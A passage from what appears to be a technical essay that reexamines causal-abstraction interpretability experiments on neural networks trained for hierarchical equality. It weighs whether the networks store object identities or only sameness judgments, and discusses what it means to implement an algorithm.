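| 32 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 8 | 0.51 |

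Some of these searches probably used too few directions. Each object is a list of four numbers in the narrower network and eight in the wider one, and replacing an object completely should take about as many directions as it has numbers. If this inference from the sizes is right, only the searches with k = 8 and k = 16 test the identity model fairly. They score 0.52 and 0.49 in the first layer, no better than the rest.

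The test's difficulty also depends on how often w′ equals x. Geiger and colleagues describe sampling a source but don't mention arranging such matches, which almost never happen by chance. If they didn't arrange any, every swap should produce a mismatched left pair, and a swap can do that without copying an object's identity. For example, in the hand-built network, whose first layer holds only differences between objects, we could copy the two neurons for one coordinate. The left pair would then count as mismatched unless it matched in both the base and the source, so three swaps in four would be correct. The best score of 0.52 is easier to explain if the program made w′ equal x about half the time. Swaps would then have to produce matches as well as mismatches, which takes a fairly complete copy of the object.

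### Searching inside the left-equality subspace

For the nested search, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had learned for the left equality and trained a second rotation on only its k coordinates, using the identity swaps. The second search could use half of those coordinates, rounded up, which should be enough for w if the subspace held w and x side by side.

The scores were 0.50 or 0.51 at every size. The score for k = 16 is the most informative, because the left equality had scored 0.99 there and the nested search had eight directions for an object of eight numbers. In a copying layer, the nested search could pick out the eight neurons that hold w and score about 1.00, but in the trained network it scored 0.51. Unless the search got stuck, as the left-equality search seems to have done in the narrower network, these 16 directions don't hold a copy of w next to a copy of x.

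The smaller sizes add little evidence. At k = 1, half a direction rounds up to one, so there is only one direction for the second rotation to use, and the test just relabels the equality direction as an identity. At k = 2, a single direction would have to encode a whole object.

The nested search did succeed on BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace in layer 9 behaved like a judgment about whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 1.00. Inside it, the nested search found a word's identity with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, and the researchers concluded that the apparent judgment was a "data structure" holding two word identities. This suggests that the method can find identities, but BERT's test was easier. The nested subspaces had 32 to 128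 directions for words from a limited vocabulary, and the new word had to be more general or more specific than the base's premise word, since otherwise the correct answer would be unclear. The description of the data suggests that the source sentence paired the new word with that same premise word. If so, copying the entailment judgment alone would also have given the correct answer, and the high score would be weak evidence for word identities.

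### Differences as a third possibility

Geiger and colleagues conclude that the equality network encodes a relation "entirely abstracted from the entities" being compared. They call this a foundational result about how symbolic and neural architectures can coexist.

The failed searches don't quite establish that the network stores the objects' identities, because a layer can store more than whether two objects are equal without storing the objects themselves. In the hand-built network, w = (0.5, 0.2) and x = (0.1, 0.6) produce the activations 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4. Adding 0.1 to every number in both objects leaves these activations unchanged, so nobody could recover the objects from them. But the activations still show how much the objects differ in each number, and in which direction.

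Neither search would find w in such a layer. To replace w with w′, a swap would have to produce the difference w′ − x, but the source supplies only w′ − x′. If w′ equals x half the time, the identity scores should be close to 50%, as they would be for a layer that stored a yes or no. The high equality scores with only one or two directions are better evidence that the network condenses each pair, though they are also compatible with the network storing a graded quantity, such as the distance between the two objects.

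### Whether the identities survive

Sutter and colleagues repeated the identity search on their own networks and also got about 50%, whether they swapped whole neurons, coordinates after a rotation, or coordinates produced by a flexible non-linear map. This surprised them because they had proved that some invertible map must succeed under certain assumptions, one of which is that a layer never gives two different inputs the same hidden state. They then investigated whether the networks had discarded the identities or the map had failed to isolate them.

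They first measured accuracy on the swaps used for training, where a map doesn't need to generalise. The non-linear map scored no higher than 0.55 with 1.28 million swaps, but above 0.99 with 1,000. They inferred that the map lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. That seems plausible, but a flexible map can memorise 1,000 answers, so the second score is weak evidence that the layer holds an orderly copy of the first object.

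Next, they ran 1.28 million random inputs through a network and found no duplicate hidden states in any of ten repetitions. A layer that stored only the two judgments would have four states, so the trained network must store more than those judgments. It also differs from the hand-built network, where every input of the form AABB sets the whole first layer to zero.

But a layer can have distinct states without storing the objects' complete identities. A layer that kept only a few numbers about each input would also pass, because random lists of real numbers almost never coincide. ReLU probably discards some information. If six of the 16 neurons are at zero, the other ten describe the state, and ten numbers can't determine all 16 numbers in an input of the form ABCD, though they might still determine w.

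Sutter and colleagues also measured how close hidden states are to each other, comparing the 1.28 million samples with a random subset of 10,000. The table gives the smallest distance between the hidden states of two inputs, averaged over ten seeds.

| | Both equalities have the same values | At least one equality differs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Layer 2 | 0.00045 | 0.012 |
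| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

The second distance is about twice the first in the input, about 19 times as large in layer 1, and about 45 times as large in layer 3. The network seems to draw together inputs that agree on both equalities without quite merging them, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that this makes it hard for their map to separate the individual objects. However, the smallest distances measure only the closest pairs, and they vary a lot between seeds. The distance of 0.00057, for example, has a standard deviation of 0.00045.

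The scores during training support the same conclusion. The non-linear maps had some success with the identity model in the first half of training, especially in layer 3, but this faded in the second half. The first object may have become harder to isolate as the network learned the task, or the network may have stopped using it.

### Present, separable and used

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different properties. Information about w is present in a layer if the activations at least partly determine w. It is separable by a rotation if w has its own directions, which we can overwrite without changing anything else. The network uses this information if changing it changes the answer.

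The search for duplicate states is evidence only about whether w is present. An identity swap with a rotation succeeds only if w is separable and the later layers still compare it with x. Suppose the first layer has already compared the two objects but also passes on a perfect copy of w in four directions that the later layers do not use. An identity swap would replace that copy without affecting the answer, so the score would be about 50% even though w was present and perfectly separable.

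The low identity scores are therefore evidence against a procedure in which the first layer passes on separate copies of the objects and a later layer compares them, but not evidence that the network has discarded the identities. The scores could also be low even if a later layer does compare the objects, because the network might store w in a form that no rotation can isolate, for example in neurons that apply ReLU to a mixture of several objects. The non-linear map was meant to cover such cases, but it may not have been powerful enough.

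### What it means to implement the algorithm

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues define implementation in a way that allows for leftover information. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction, as defined earlier, of some permitted translation of the system. A translation redescribes the system's states in new variables through a one-to-one function, so no information is lost.

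The algorithm for hierarchical equality is a tree in which two equality judgments feed into a third. Geiger and colleagues consider rotating one hidden layer a modest translation, and they hold that it is enough for the trained network.

Even the copying layer satisfies this definition. We can group the neurons that hold w and x, and interpret the group as "true" if the two copies match. Replacing the group's activations then has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts, because the later layers carry out the comparison. A network can therefore implement the tree-shaped algorithm whether this layer stores sameness or the objects' identities. The nested search tests a further claim about how much of the comparison the network has finished by this layer.

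Geiger and colleagues treat representation separately. For part of a system to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. Successful swaps are good evidence that the left-equality subspace meets the first two conditions, but it is harder to tell whether it meets the third. If two vectors are distinct but extremely close, the network will probably treat them as the same. This seems to be an error if the subspace represents exact equality, but an algorithm with a variable for "nearly the same" would fit the network better, and under that algorithm it is not an error.

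They respond that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, perhaps because it predicts more, or because a larger system corrects departures from it. The second reason is somewhat persuasive here, since the training labels depended on exact equality and gradient descent penalised every departure that the training data exposed.

They also argue that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new kinds of input. Their example is a child who succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the task should still be easy when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain. The trained network's test vectors were new, but they were random vectors like those used in training. Its success is therefore evidence that it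 judges sameness for vectors of that kind, but doesn't show whether it can do so for other kinds of input.
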